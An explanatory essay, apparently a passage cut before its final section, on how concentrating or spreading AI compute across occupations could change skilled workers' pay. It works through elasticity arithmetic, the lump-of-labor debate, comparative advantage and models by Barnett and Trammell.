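# How the Allocation of AI Compute Across Occupations Affects Skilled Workers' Wages

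## Concentrated or spread: the question and the economics it needs

AI systems that write code, review contracts or read medical scans run on compute, which is the capacity of chips, data centers and the power behind them. Compute is finite at any moment, and the same chips can be switched between occupations within a day. How compute is divided therefore affects how much AI labor each profession has to compete with, where AI labor means the work AI systems do, counted by the hours a person would need for the same work. Economists disagree about what this competition will do to skilled workers' pay, partly because they disagree about how capable AI will become and partly because they disagree about where the AI labor will go. The allocation is concentrated if most AI labor goes into one or a few occupations, and spread if it goes into many in proportion to their size.

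### One million AI workers

Suppose AI labor equal to that of 1 million workers all enters a single occupation of 2 million people, and suppose it is a perfect substitute for them. The occupation now has 50% more labor, and customers will buy the extra output only at a lower price. The size of the price drop depends on the demand elasticity, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1%. With an elasticity of 1.5, the price of the work, and the wage with it, falls to 1.5^(−1/1.5), or 0.76, of its old level, a pay cut of about 24%. Customers spend about 14% more on the occupation in total, but a third of their total spending now goes to the owners of the AI.

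If the same million are spread over a workforce of 160 million, roughly the size of the American one, the occupation of 2 million gets only 12,500 of them. Every other occupation also gets its proportional share, so relative wages do not change. Total labor rises by 0.6%. If the stock of machines, buildings and other capital stays fixed, each worker has slightly less of it to work with, and the average wage falls by about 0.2%. This figure assumes the standard textbook production function (Cobb–Douglas) and that capital earns a third of all income, so each extra percent of labor lowers the wage by a third of a percent. The one-third share fits the historical split of about 60% to wages and 30 to 40% to capital that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave in a June 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell.

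Spreading AI labor evenly across occupations protects wages only while the amount is small relative to the workforce, or while other inputs grow in step with it. Evenly spread AI labor equal to 16 million workers lowers the average wage by 3%. An amount equal to the whole workforce lowers it by about 21%, and ten times the workforce lowers it by 55%. If the capital stock doubles when the labor supply doubles, the 21% loss disappears.

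Economists disagree about whether they will keep pace. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, proves that if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs, the sum of all wages never falls below its level before AI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so their labor must be worth at least as much as it was then. Restrepo adds that the proof fails if the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for some other finite resource. Fixed capital in the 160-million example is such a resource. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in *AGI Scenarios*, likewise find that scarce factors nobody can reproduce may deepen a fall in wages. A more pessimistic essay from the research group Epoch AI, *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, puts the chance of that outcome within 20 years at roughly one in three.

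A million is a plausible number. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* compared the tokens (chunks of text) that OpenAI's hardware could process in a day with the number that would match a person's working day. It estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million, and only on tasks that AI could already do. If we take the middle figure at face value, the same arithmetic gives a 1.4% fall in the average wage when the digital workers are spread over 160 million people. When they are all in the occupation of 2 million, pay there falls by 63%.

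### What sets pay in an occupation

The arithmetic rests on the claim that pay follows the value of the marginal product. The marginal product is the extra output from one more unit of an input, here an hour of work, and its value is that output times its price. An employer who pays more than this loses money on the hour, while one who pays less can expect a competitor to offer the worker a better deal. Pay therefore depends on the value of the last hour the firm buys, which may be far less than the value of the average hour.

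AI can push the two parts of this value in opposite directions. *Will programmer compensation decouple from productivity?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a software company has a limited list of valuable features to build, and faster programmers get through it sooner. If AI doubles the number of features a programmer finishes in an hour, but the next feature is worth only 40% of what the marginal one used to be, an hour of the programmer's work is worth a fifth less than before.

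An occupation is also a bundle of tasks, and AI rarely takes on all of them at once. In the Patel interview, Imas gives the example of a doctor, who fills out insurance documents and calls pharmaceutical companies as well as seeing patients. This limits how much AI labor an occupation can absorb. If AI can do tasks that take up a quarter of the hours in the occupation of 2 million, there is room for the labor of 500,000 workers at the current volume of business. The other half of the million has nothing to do there unless customers want much more of those tasks. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, examine how the value of human expertise changes across activities and occupations, and decline to predict which occupations will thrive.

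Two inputs are substitutes if a fall in the price of one lowers demand for the other, and complements if it raises demand. AI that fills out insurance forms substitutes for the hours a doctor spends on them, but it may complement the doctor if visits get cheaper and more patients come. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), the wages of substitutable workers fall during the transition, while the wages of complementary workers rise throughout because employers need complementary workers both to build AI and to use it.

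The effect on pay is sensitive to three elasticities. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, the concentrated million cuts pay by 24%. The cut is 56% if the elasticity is 0.5, and 13% if it is 3. The substitution elasticity measures how readily producers swap one input for another as relative prices change. The example assumes it is infinite, which is the worst case for the workers. At the other extreme, firms must use people and AI in fixed proportions, so cheaper AI gives them no reason to replace anyone. The reallocation elasticity measures how readily workers move between occupations as relative pay changes. If 300,000 of the 2 million leave for other work, those who stay lose 18% instead of 24%.

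Nobody has good values for most of these numbers, and the 1.5 above is an illustration. Imas said that economists lack data on consumer demand elasticities and called for a "Manhattan Project for data".

### The price of compute

The price of compute is the cost of using one unit for an hour. It is often measured by the rent on Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 per chip-hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53.

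The rent on a chip reflects its opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative given up when a resource goes to one purpose. A chip used to draft contracts can't write software at the same time, so the law firm has to outbid the software company. In equilibrium the price equals the value of compute in its best marginal use. An H100 cost more to rent in 2026 than three years earlier, although newer chips are far better. Patel's explanation was that smarter models had made an hour on any chip more valuable, which raised its opportunity cost. The comparative-advantage case for optimism about pay, which the economics blogger Noah Smith makes in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, also rests on opportunity cost.

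Chip rents also move for reasons that have little to do with the value of a lawyer's or a programmer's work, so a change in rents is weak evidence about wages by itself. Sing Tao Daily (2026), in *Nvidia's share price halves while rents on older chips rise sixty percent*, reported that H100 rents had risen nearly 60% in a year, which some analysts attributed to tight credit. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* then described a sudden oversupply of newer chips at the end of November. Cailian Press (2026), in *Nvidia chip rental prices reportedly plunge by up to 40%*, reported that prices on multi-year contracts for some top chips had fallen by 30 to 40% within weeks. The reasons included a new American export rule that left surplus chips at home, more expensive financing, and delays in building data centers.

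The price of an hour of AI labor also differs from the price of a chip-hour, and it can fall even while chips get more expensive. A report listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page found that since 2023 the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year.

Where AI and people are perfect substitutes, the cost of the equivalent AI labor puts a ceiling on pay. Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, gives this ceiling as λ × k × r, where λ is the number of AI hours that match one human hour, k is the compute needed for one hour of AI labor, and r is the rent on compute. Zhu's illustrative value for a frontier model is one H100-hour per hour of senior knowledge work. If one AI hour matches one human hour, the ceiling at October's rent is $2.74 an hour. This ceiling applies only to tasks where AI is a near-perfect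 substitute. In the model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a worker with exactly the AI's capabilities is worth the cost of one machine, but a worker with a different mix of strengths can earn more, even if the AI is better in one of them.

### Who decides where compute goes

No one assigns compute to occupations. The allocation is the sum of decisions that different parties make for their own reasons.

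Firms that buy tokens decide which departments use AI and how heavily. They use it most where an hour of AI work saves or earns the most money, which tends to be where labor is expensive. For example, Epoch AI estimates that a debugging job that takes an engineer an hour, at $50 to $100, cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5.

AI companies set the prices and usage limits that those firms face, and they decide how much compute reaches customers. Epoch AI estimated that around 44% of OpenAI's compute served users in 2025, with the rest going to training and experiments. The compute used for experiments is itself a concentrated allocation, because it goes to AI research. The leading laboratories don't control most of the supply, however. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s and concludes that most of the world's AI compute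 probably goes to something other than frontier AI. Cloud providers sell capacity to any customer and change their prices quickly. Scott (2026) reported in *Nebius Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* that Nebius raised its hourly rates on four Nvidia chips by 17 to 21% from October 1.

Developers also decide what to train the models to do, a slower decision that may matter more. If a model has had years of training on code and little on structural engineering, AI labor will go into software however much employers of structural engineers would pay for it. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) studies how labor income depends on which abilities developers improve.

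### Limits of compute and limits of capability

An occupation can be free of AI competition for two reasons. AI may be able to do the work, but the compute is more valuable elsewhere, or AI may be unable to do the work with any amount of compute. Restrepo's model expresses both with one number, the compute needed to replicate a unit of a given kind of work. This number is finite but too high to justify using AI if the limit is compute, and infinite if the limit is capability.

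Restrepo finds that wages adjust differently depending on whether compute or capability limits automation. When compute is the constraint, firms automate a task only once they have enough compute to make it worthwhile. Wages change continuously, and workers gradually move from the automated tasks to others they can do. When capability is the constraint, firms already have the compute and automate a task as soon as a method works, so wages can jump up or down. When firms automate a skill's last remaining task, workers with that skill take a sudden pay cut, because they have no other task to move to and lose the premium they earned for being the only ones who could do it.

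How widely compute is spread depends partly on how many kinds of skilled work AI can do. If AI could do every kind, scarce compute would go to the highest bidders across the whole economy. If it is good at only a few kinds, building more data centers adds compute to those few without spreading it to other occupations.

The gap between Zhu's ceiling and actual salaries hints at which limit binds. If an AI hour that cost a few dollars could fully replace an hour of skilled work, firms would keep buying AI hours until pay in that occupation fell to match. Where pay remains many times higher, something other than the cost of renting chips is probably holding AI back. That obstacle may be autonomy rather than raw ability. *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) stresses autonomy, meaning whether AI can finish a job without any human involvement. In radiology, for example, models beat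 radiologists on some benchmarks by 2017, yet demand and wages for radiologists later reached record highs because variation in real cases and legal liability kept a person in every job. Garicano also includes the work of turning a messy need into a task that AI can attempt and someone can check. Both obstacles affect wages much as limits on capability do, because cheaper chips don't remove them.

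### The kinds of evidence

Verbal arguments can show that a conclusion does not follow from its premises, but not how large an effect is. Formal models make the logic more rigorous, though their results still depend on what their builders assume to be scarce. Estimated models of occupations put numbers on the elasticities, using data from periods when the newcomers were older kinds of machines or human workers. Past influxes of skilled workers are the closest comparison to a concentrated influx of a million AI workers, but immigrants and new graduates, unlike AI, spend their wages, rent homes and change careers. Spending and usage records show where compute is used, but not how it affects pay. The most direct evidence comes from software engineering, where trials measure AI's effect on output, and payrolls, job postings and wage surveys track developers' jobs and pay. However, interest rates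 and earlier overhiring were affecting that labor market at the same time.

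## The lump-of-labor objection: what it refutes and what it leaves standing

Critics often say that predictions of AI lowering pay commit the lump-of-labor fallacy, which is to assume that an economy has a fixed amount of work to do. This objection refutes some predictions, but many arguments that pay will fall don't make that assumption. In the example of 1 million AI workers entering an occupation of 2 million people, pay fell by 24% even though nobody lost a job and customers bought 50% more of the work.

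### The history of the phrase

Around 1890, a dockyard worker who made washers told a visitor that he had roughly doubled his output since going on piece rates. He felt guilty because he was "taking away the work of another man." Schloss, in *Methods of Industrial Remuneration* (1892), named the belief behind this remark "the theory of the Lump of Labour." Workers who held it thought there was a fixed amount of work to do, and that each of them should do less so that it would go around. Schloss answered that, by the same reasoning, farmers should swap steam ploughs for wooden ones, and finally scratch the ground with their fingers.

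Schloss's objection was narrow. He favored an eight-hour day and wrote that the length of the working day was a separate question. He also exempted tin-plate workers, who limited output because a glut would lower the price of tin plate and then their wages. Their reasoning was about the price of one product and did not depend on any belief about the total amount of work.

Later economists turned the phrase against proposals for shorter hours. Walker, in *The "Lump-of-Labor" Case Against Work-Sharing*, traces it through Paul Samuelson's textbook and three economics dictionaries from the 1990s. The dictionaries agree on what the fallacy is, but each gives a different reason why it is wrong. Walker mainly objects that economists attribute the belief to their opponents without evidence. In a blog post, *'I don't have to show you any stinking badges.'* (2016), he points to an 1890 New York State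 survey in which over 600 union locals explained their views on the eight-hour day. By his count, none claimed there was only a certain quantity of work. Some economists now acknowledge the habit. *The Nastiest Motives of Nasty People* (2018) quotes a 2017 paper by Tito Boeri and colleagues that calls economists "active militants against the concept of the lump of labor" and cites Walker.

Walker probably goes too far in treating the belief as an invention. Schloss quotes a rule of a Bradford laborers' lodge that warned members against doing double work, because doing so left others without a job all year. But even that rule may have reflected a reasonable view of how much work there was in one trade in one town.

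### What the fallacy assumes

The lump-of-labor fallacy is to hold the total amount of work constant as AI labor grows, even though cheaper work changes how much work customers buy. Let H be all the hours of work done in an economy, L the hours that people work and M the hours of AI labor. By definition, H = L + M. If H were fixed, each extra hour of AI labor would remove an hour of human work, and AI labor equal to 16 million workers would put 16 million people out of a job.

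The standard argument for why H grows starts with firms adopting a machine because it lowers their costs. Competition makes them pass some of the saving on in lower prices, which raises customers' real income. Customers spend the extra income on more of the same product or on something else, and the firms that make what they buy hire more people.

Ricardo gives an early version of this argument in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. If machinery lets the same workers make four times as many stockings but customers want only twice as many, half of the stocking makers lose their jobs. The capital that employed them still exists, and its owners want a return on it, so they hire workers to make something else. Ricardo didn't expect them to run out of things to make, because he agreed with Adam Smith that people can eat only so much but their desire for clothes, furniture and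 buildings has no obvious limit.

American farming later followed this pattern. About 40% of workers farmed in 1900 and less than 2% do today, although the country produces far more food. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, explains that cheaper food raised real incomes and that richer households spent more on manufactured goods and then on services. He cites an estimate by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes account for over 75% of such shifts between sectors, and changes in relative prices for about a quarter.

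Spending also moves toward whatever machines still do badly. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) gives the example of corn, which costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm but about $4 a pound as corn chips. Most of the difference pays for trucking, processing, packaging and shops, where people still do much of the work.

### Ricardo's second thoughts

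In the June 2026 interview with Patel, Imas cited Ricardo as a warning to forecasters. Ricardo first expected machines to benefit everyone and later feared that they would cause unemployment and unrest. Machines took over the jobs Ricardo knew, but the share of prime-age Americans with a job is now higher than at any time except around 2000. Imas said Ricardo had committed the lump-of-labor fallacy by not considering that new jobs would appear, many of them in services.

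This is unfair to Ricardo. In a chapter he added in 1821, he told the story of the stocking makers to summarize an opinion he had held and now partly rejected. In his new argument, a capitalist has £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 to pay workers, who produce goods worth £15,000 a year, leaving a profit of £2,000. One year he has half of them build a machine, and he ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. Once he has spent his £2,000 profit, he has only £5,500 left for wages. His profit is no lower than before, so he has no reason to regret the machine, but he can no longer employ most of his workers.

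This example does not assume a fixed amount of work. The workers lose because money that used to pay wages is now invested in a machine. Ricardo also thought the damage could be temporary, since cheaper goods would let capitalists save more and eventually hire more. He named domestic service as one kind of work that might grow. He admitted that he had assumed a sudden invention, whereas real ones spread gradually.

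The long record of new jobs is good evidence against predicting permanent mass unemployment from a list of jobs that AI can do. Anyone who makes that prediction has to explain which of the four steps will fail this time.

If AI is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces, the savings create little demand for other goods and services. Suppose an occupation accounts for 1% of all spending. If AI does the work 5% more cheaply, customers save only 0.05% of their spending, although the whole occupation may be out of work. If AI is 90% cheaper, they save 0.9%. Trammell considers the case of small savings possible but unlikely, because technology able to replace so many people would probably also make the economy grow fast.

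Trammell has more doubts about the last step. He points out that people still do part of the work behind every product. Even for computers and electronics, only about half of the value goes to capital once you count the work that went into the parts and machines. He expects AI and robots to take over the entire supply chain of at least some goods, and customers could then spend the money they save on new products that nobody has to be hired to make. He suggests that a Mongolian economist in the distant past might have predicted that machines would meet all demand for yurts and yogurt, leaving people to spend their money on singers. Instead, people found many other machine-made things to buy. Imas puts more weight on services that customers want a person to provide.

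### Pay in a single occupation

Even if all four steps work, they protect workers only as a group and over time. The economist Robert Hoxie made this point in 1917, in a passage reprinted in *Hoxie on “Fixed Group Demand Theory” (the “lump of labor”)* (2017). He accepted that the economists' argument held for society in the long run, but objected that for the workers concerned "there is no society as a whole."

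The stocking makers show why. If labor is the only cost and wages stay the same, a fourfold rise in output per worker cuts the price to a quarter. Customers then buy twice as many stockings, which implies a demand elasticity of 0.5, so half of the workers have to find another trade. If none can and they all keep making stockings, output quadruples, the price falls to a sixteenth of its original level, and each worker earns a quarter of the old wage. With an elasticity of 1.5, the same machine would raise their pay by 59% if they all stayed.

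Customers who save money on stockings spend most of it elsewhere, so the new jobs are spread over the economy while the losses stay in one trade. This is why concentrating AI labor in one occupation can hurt its workers even when the economy is growing and jobs are plentiful. The new spending helps those workers only if they can move into the jobs it creates.

### Lower pay with everyone at work

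Pay can also fall while employment rises, as it did for English handloom weavers. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, describe how spinning machines first made weavers prosperous. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours in the early 1700s but only 300 by about 1795. Cheap, plentiful yarn created work for weavers, and many displaced spinners became weavers themselves. Weavers' pay then fell from 240 pence a week in 1806 to 99 in 1820. Over the same years, total employment in the cotton industry rose from 274,000 to 336,000. The number of handloom weavers also rose, from perhaps 200,000 in 1815 to 240,000 in 1820.

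Acemoglu and Johnson tie this collapse to the power loom and think it helped change Ricardo's mind. But cotton factories employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820, so the looms probably explain only part of the fall. Weaving was also easy to learn, and people had crowded into it. Whether the competition came from machines or from newcomers, the weavers' pay fell by more than half even though the industry had no shortage of work.

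Telephone operators had a milder version of this experience. Automatic switching replaced them over about 20 years starting in 1920. According to Imas, they found other work, but at lower pay.

AI might lower pay in similar ways, for example by learning new work faster than people can retrain. A truck driver who trains to build data centers could finish the course after machines have taken over most of the construction, and would then have to accept whatever job is left.

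Pay can fall even if the same people keep doing the same work. Employers who can't observe how hard people work sometimes pay more than the market rate, so that employees have something to lose by slacking. AI could check a full day's recording of an office worker's screen at almost no cost, which would give the employer less reason to pay extra. Acemoglu and Johnson note that monitoring technology can shift earnings from workers to firms. The size of the effect would depend on how much of skilled workers' pay is this premium.

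### Competition for land, energy and attention

Workers need inputs besides their own labor, and AI may make better use of those inputs. A farmer, for example, produces almost nothing without land, seed or a tractor. If an AI-run farm gets more out of an acre, its owner can offer a higher rent, and the farmer loses the land no matter how much food customers want. Similarly, salespeople could lose access to a limited stock of goods, and film directors could lose viewers' limited time.

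Ricardo made a version of this argument too. He imagined a farm with 100 men, whose owner finds that the food for 50 of them would yield more if it went to horses, and makes the switch. Unless the farm's income grows enough to support both the horses and the men, the men are worse off. This happens because food is scarce and horses turn it into more output than the men do. The argument doesn't assume a fixed amount of work either.

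Competition for a finite resource of this kind is the exception to Restrepo's result that AI cannot lower total wages. Workers may lose through higher prices even if their money wages don't fall. Suppose someone earns $100 and spends half of it on housing, food and energy. If those prices double and all other prices halve, the same purchases cost $125, so a $100 wage buys a fifth less than before.

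### Programmers and the demand for software

Some programmers say that coding agents let them ship work two or three times as fast, yet their pay has not changed. One explanation is that employers pay roughly what it takes to hire someone with a given level of skill, rather than according to how much each programmer produces. Coding agents let each programmer write more code and let more people write usable code, so they increase the supply of programming and hold down programmers' wages.

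In this argument, employers buy more code than before but don't have to pay as much for it. Because the amount of programming isn't fixed, the argument is not a lump-of-labor fallacy.

A better reply is that cheaper software creates demand for more software. Features that were not worth building become worthwhile, and organizations that could never afford custom software start to order it. This is often called the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. More software also means more systems to connect, repair and supervise, so coding agents may complement experienced engineers. But programmers who make this reply don't necessarily expect pay to rise as fast as output.

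The two sides disagree about the size of the demand elasticity. Suppose coding agents double each programmer's output, cost almost nothing, and still need a programmer to run them. The table shows how pay changes if the number of programmers stays the same, and if it grows by half because programming has become easier to learn.

| Demand elasticity for programming | Pay, same number of programmers | Pay, 50% more programmers |
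|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −50% | −78% |
| 1 | no change | −33% |
| 1.5 | +26% | −4% |
| 3 | +59% | +39% |

If no new programmers enter the field, pay rises when the elasticity is above 1. If the number of programmers grows by 50%, pay rises only when the elasticity is above about 1.6. At the software company where the next feature is worth only 40% of what the marginal one used to be, the elasticity is about 0.76, so faster programming lowers pay in both cases. If coding agents can work without a programmer, they are substitutes for programmers, and pay falls at any elasticity, as it did with the million AI workers.

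Economists could measure this elasticity, but they would need to know how far the price fell as well as how much software output grew. They would also have to distinguish demand for software from demand for coding. If coding makes up half the cost of a finished product and other costs don't change, a 10% cut in the price of coding lowers the product's price by only 5%. An elasticity of 3 for software then means an elasticity of only about 1.5 for coding.

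The elasticity is also likely to rise over time, since companies need a while to think of new uses for cheap software. Programmers' pay could therefore fall at first and recover later, unless AI becomes able to do the new work without them as fast as companies come up with it.

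## Comparative advantage when compute is scarce

Growing demand for skilled work helps skilled workers only if employers hire people to meet it. Noah Smith argued in 2024 that employers may still hire people even if AI becomes better than them at everything. Compute is limited, so using it for one job means not using it for another, and people can keep the jobs that aren't worth the compute. This is a good reason to expect that people will have work, but a much weaker reason to expect that skilled work will pay what it does now.

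### Why a better worker hires a worse one

A person has a comparative advantage in a job if they would give up less other work to do it than someone else would. Smith's Noahpinion post uses a textbook example of an investor who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because typing would take time away from deals.

Suppose the investor makes $1,000 an hour from deals and types twice as fast as the secretary. An hour of the secretary's typing then saves him half an hour, worth $500. But he won't pay $500 if other secretaries will do the job for $30. Comparative advantage explains why the secretary has a job, but the pay depends on competition. If he could hire copies of himself at $40 an hour, he would pay a secretary no more than $20.

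Smith argues that compute limits how many near-copies of skilled workers AI can provide. In his example, a unit of compute produces $1,000 of value when used for an hour-long patient appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. The same compute could produce $2,000 in electrical engineering, so using it for the appointment would lose $1,000 of value. The human doctor therefore sees the patient.

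This works only while compute stays expensive. If its price fell to $900, a patient would gain $100 by seeing the AI, and the doctor would have to charge less than $100 to compete. If compute fell below $800, patients would prefer the AI even if the doctor worked for free. The doctor would still have a comparative advantage in something, but it might not be medicine.

### The engineer's $40

Suppose a chip-hour can either replace one hour of an engineer's work or earn $40 in drug design. The chip's owner won't rent it to an engineering firm for less than $40 an hour, so AI can't undercut an engineer who charges $39.

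The same $40, however, can lower the pay of engineers who now earn $75 an hour. Engineering firms will rent chips rather than pay them $75, and if there is plenty of compute in drug design to draw on, engineers' pay falls to about $40. They keep their jobs but lose 47% of their pay. The $40 limits how far competition from chips can lower pay, but pay can fall further if workers from other occupations retrain as engineers.

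The engineers are protected because AI is also useful for other work. If AI could do only engineering, the chip's owner would have no $40 alternative and would rent it out for any price above the cost of running it. As long as compute is scarce, an AI that is good at many kinds of work therefore threatens more occupations but puts less pressure on each one.

If companies build so many chips that the last chip-hour in drug design earns only $2, AI can undercut any engineer who charges more than $2. Smith's readers often raise this objection, and he replies that opportunity cost still matters however much compute there is. He argues that more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more from AI, so the value of AI's best uses keeps rising.

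Smith is right that the opportunity cost of compute never reaches zero, but it doesn't have to rise either. If the demand elasticity for compute is 1.5, the price falls from $40 to $2 when supply grows 89-fold. If demand at every price also doubles because people are richer, the same price drop takes a 179-fold increase in supply. Demand can outrun supply for years, and the rise in H100 rents between 2023 and 2026 suggests that it sometimes does, but Smith's reply holds only if demand keeps up with supply indefinitely.

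Better models have a similar effect if they improve faster at engineering than at other work. If a new model can do an hour of the engineer's work in a tenth of a chip-hour, and a chip-hour still earns $40 in drug design, the engineer's protection drops from $40 to $4. The protection stays at $40 if the model is also ten times as productive in drug design and the extra drugs are as valuable as the earlier ones, because a chip-hour then earns $400 there.

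Restrepo derives a similar limit for a whole economy. In that economy, wages converge to the opportunity cost of the compute needed to do the same work, and a large enough stock of compute ends the strict division of labor between people and AI.

### A limit that binds AI and not people

Smith's conclusion depends on a constraint that applies to AI but not to people. The investor's time is such a constraint, since the secretary doesn't use any of it. Compute is another, because people don't need chips to think, but energy and land are not, because people need both.

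Smith uses horses to show the danger. Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, but they needed urban land for stables and people to look after them, and both had become more valuable in other uses. If energy is the only bottleneck on compute, AI's owners could bid up the price of energy until people can't afford fuel or food. Smith thought in 2024 that other bottlenecks would probably matter more. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be making chips expensive.

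When he reposted the essay in 2026, Smith added a preface stressing that he had called well-paid work for everyone possible, not certain. He also supported some legal limit on data centers. In a later post, *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* (2026), he writes that competition for natural resources was the real point of his original argument. To address it, he suggests redistributing income from AI or reserving enough resources for people. Data centers already use more than 7% of American electricity, and New York and Texas both paused construction in the summer of 2026. Smith supports limits in the long run but thinks bans now would cut off the country's main source of growth.

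A limit on data centers would help the engineer by keeping the value of a chip-hour in drug design from falling toward $2, but the protection would be incomplete. Smith points out that AI can run as well from Texas as from New York, and by the same logic an American firm could buy its engineering from a data center abroad. Better models would also get more engineering out of the same chips. And a limit on total compute wouldn't stop firms from directing most of it at one profession.

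Smith also worries about how quickly comparative advantage could shift. Chips can be reassigned to another occupation within a day, but training a doctor takes about a decade. Medicine might become an AI job, then turn back into a human job ten years later when better uses for the compute appear. By then, medical schools would have deteriorated.

### Barnett's case for very low wages

In a January 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett argues against the idea that comparative advantage protects wages. The principle implies that people and AI both gain from specializing and trading, but not that people gain enough to live on. A person can always find work by accepting a low enough wage, but that wage may not cover the price of food.

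Barnett considers AI that can do every job a person can, including physical ones. He starts from a standard production function:

Y = A × L^a × K^b

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labor and K is capital. The exponents a and b are positive and add up to 1 or less. The wage equals labor's marginal product:

wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b

Since a is less than 1, the exponent on L is negative, so more labor lowers the wage. More capital or better technology raises it. If AI is a perfect substitute for people, each AI worker adds to L.

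Barnett expects AI labor to grow faster than other capital, at least at first. The world's compute doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railroad network would take a huge effort. Suppose the exponents in the production function are two thirds for labor (a) and one third for capital (b). If labor grows tenfold while capital only doubles, the wage falls by 42%. Technology would have to improve by 71% to offset that fall.

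Capital could eventually catch up, partly because AI can help build it, but land can't. Barnett adds a fixed amount of land to the function, so doubling labor and capital less than doubles output. If labor earns 60% of income, capital 30% and land 10%, a tenfold increase in both labor and capital lowers the wage by 21%. Land rents rise about eightfold, so an hour's pay rents only a tenth as much land as before. Better technology that raises wages and rents by the same proportion doesn't change that ratio, although it may let farmers grow more food on each acre. Smith worries about this same competition for resources.

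In this function, wages fall slowly as the labor supply grows. With capital fixed, the labor supply would have to grow 125,000-fold to cut wages to a fiftieth of their current level. With capital growing alongside labor and only land fixed, the labor supply would have to grow about 10^17-fold. The function probably understates the effect of scarcity, because it holds land's share of income constant however scarce land becomes. Still, adding AI workers to the equation is far from enough to push wages below subsistence.

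Barnett thinks better technology is the main reason for optimism and could keep wages up for many years. But technology can't improve forever, since growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, scarce land and energy would push wages down. In earlier centuries wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because workers starved and labor became scarce. AI removes that floor if it costs less to run than a worker costs to feed. Barnett guesses there is a two in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 100 years. He is more hopeful about people's well-being, since they could live on dividends, government support or charity.

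Some critics object that AI is a tool and should be counted as capital (K), and they point out that power looms and freight trains also replaced workers, yet wages rose. The classification matters because, in the equation, ten times as much capital more than doubles the wage. But calling AI capital doesn't settle whether one more AI system makes a worker more valuable or does the worker's job. The critics' stronger argument is that licensing rules, slow progress in robotics, and customers who want to deal with a person will keep AI from replacing everyone at once. But this is an objection to Barnett's premise about what AI can do, and some of the same critics accept his point about comparative advantage.

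### When full automation raises wages

Trammell sorts out much of this disagreement in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*. He counts AI and robots as capital and assumes they can produce everything people consume without human help, at a lower cost than people's current pay. Output then rises a lot, and workers' share of it falls a lot. The wage depends on both, so it can rise or fall.

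One of his examples is a function in which machines can do everything alone but still get some benefit from working with people:

Y = (√(AK) + √(BL))²

A and B measure how productive capital and labor are. If B and L are both 1, raising AK from 1 to 100 raises output from 4 to 121 and the wage from 2 to 11, although labor's share of income drops from 50% to 9%. If machines are perfect substitutes for people, the function is Y = AK + BL, and the wage stays at B however many machines there are.

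The table gives Trammell's results. When labor and capital both double, output doubles under constant returns to scale, less than doubles under decreasing returns, and more than doubles under increasing returns.

| Returns to scale | Machines are close but imperfect substitutes | Machines are perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | Unclear | Wages fall |
| Constant | Wages rise | Unclear |
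| Increasing | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Barnett's scenario is the one in which machines are perfect substitutes and returns are decreasing. He commented that these conditions were almost exactly his own. Trammell thinks constant returns are a reasonable approximation for now because natural resources receive only a small share of income.

Trammell also explains why wages need not fall even if a robot can do a person's work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. If robots enter every line of work and returns are constant, a kilowatt-hour produces a lot of valuable goods everywhere, so electricity becomes expensive. People who worry that no one would hire them often miss this, but they are right to worry if robots enter only their line of work, because the price of that work falls. Trammell's result for the whole economy is therefore no reason to expect wages to hold up in an occupation that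 gets far more than its share of AI labor.

If returns are constant and robots are perfect substitutes for people, the effect on wages depends on what a robot costs compared with the equipment people use. If capital earns a third of income, Trammell's equations imply that wages rise when a robot takes more than twice as much capital to build as each person previously had in equipment. Investors then add equipment before they build robots, and the extra equipment makes people more productive. If robots are cheaper than that, investors shift capital from equipment into robots and wages fall. Each further halving of the robot's cost relative to equipment lowers wages by about 21%.

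People can't easily switch occupations, so full automation can raise wages in jobs that complement machines while lowering them in others. Trammell notes that full automation could lower almost everyone's wages even when labor as a whole complements capital.

The other complication is that capital can go either into tools for workers or into production that needs no workers. When production without workers becomes more profitable, investors move capital there, and workers are left with less equipment. With the same one-third share for capital, quadrupling the productivity of production without workers halves the wage, unless the technology that helps workers doubles in productivity. Compute moves between the two uses especially easily, because the same chips can run a coding assistant that makes an engineer faster or an agent that does the engineer's job.

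Trammell doesn't think theory can predict where wages would settle if machines became perfect substitutes. He objects that Korinek and Suh's calculation that wages would be low depends on an arbitrary choice about which parameter to hold fixed. Smith relied on their calculation when he conceded that workers could lose most of the premium they earn for scarce skills, so the size of that loss is uncertain too.

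### A model with five tiers of work

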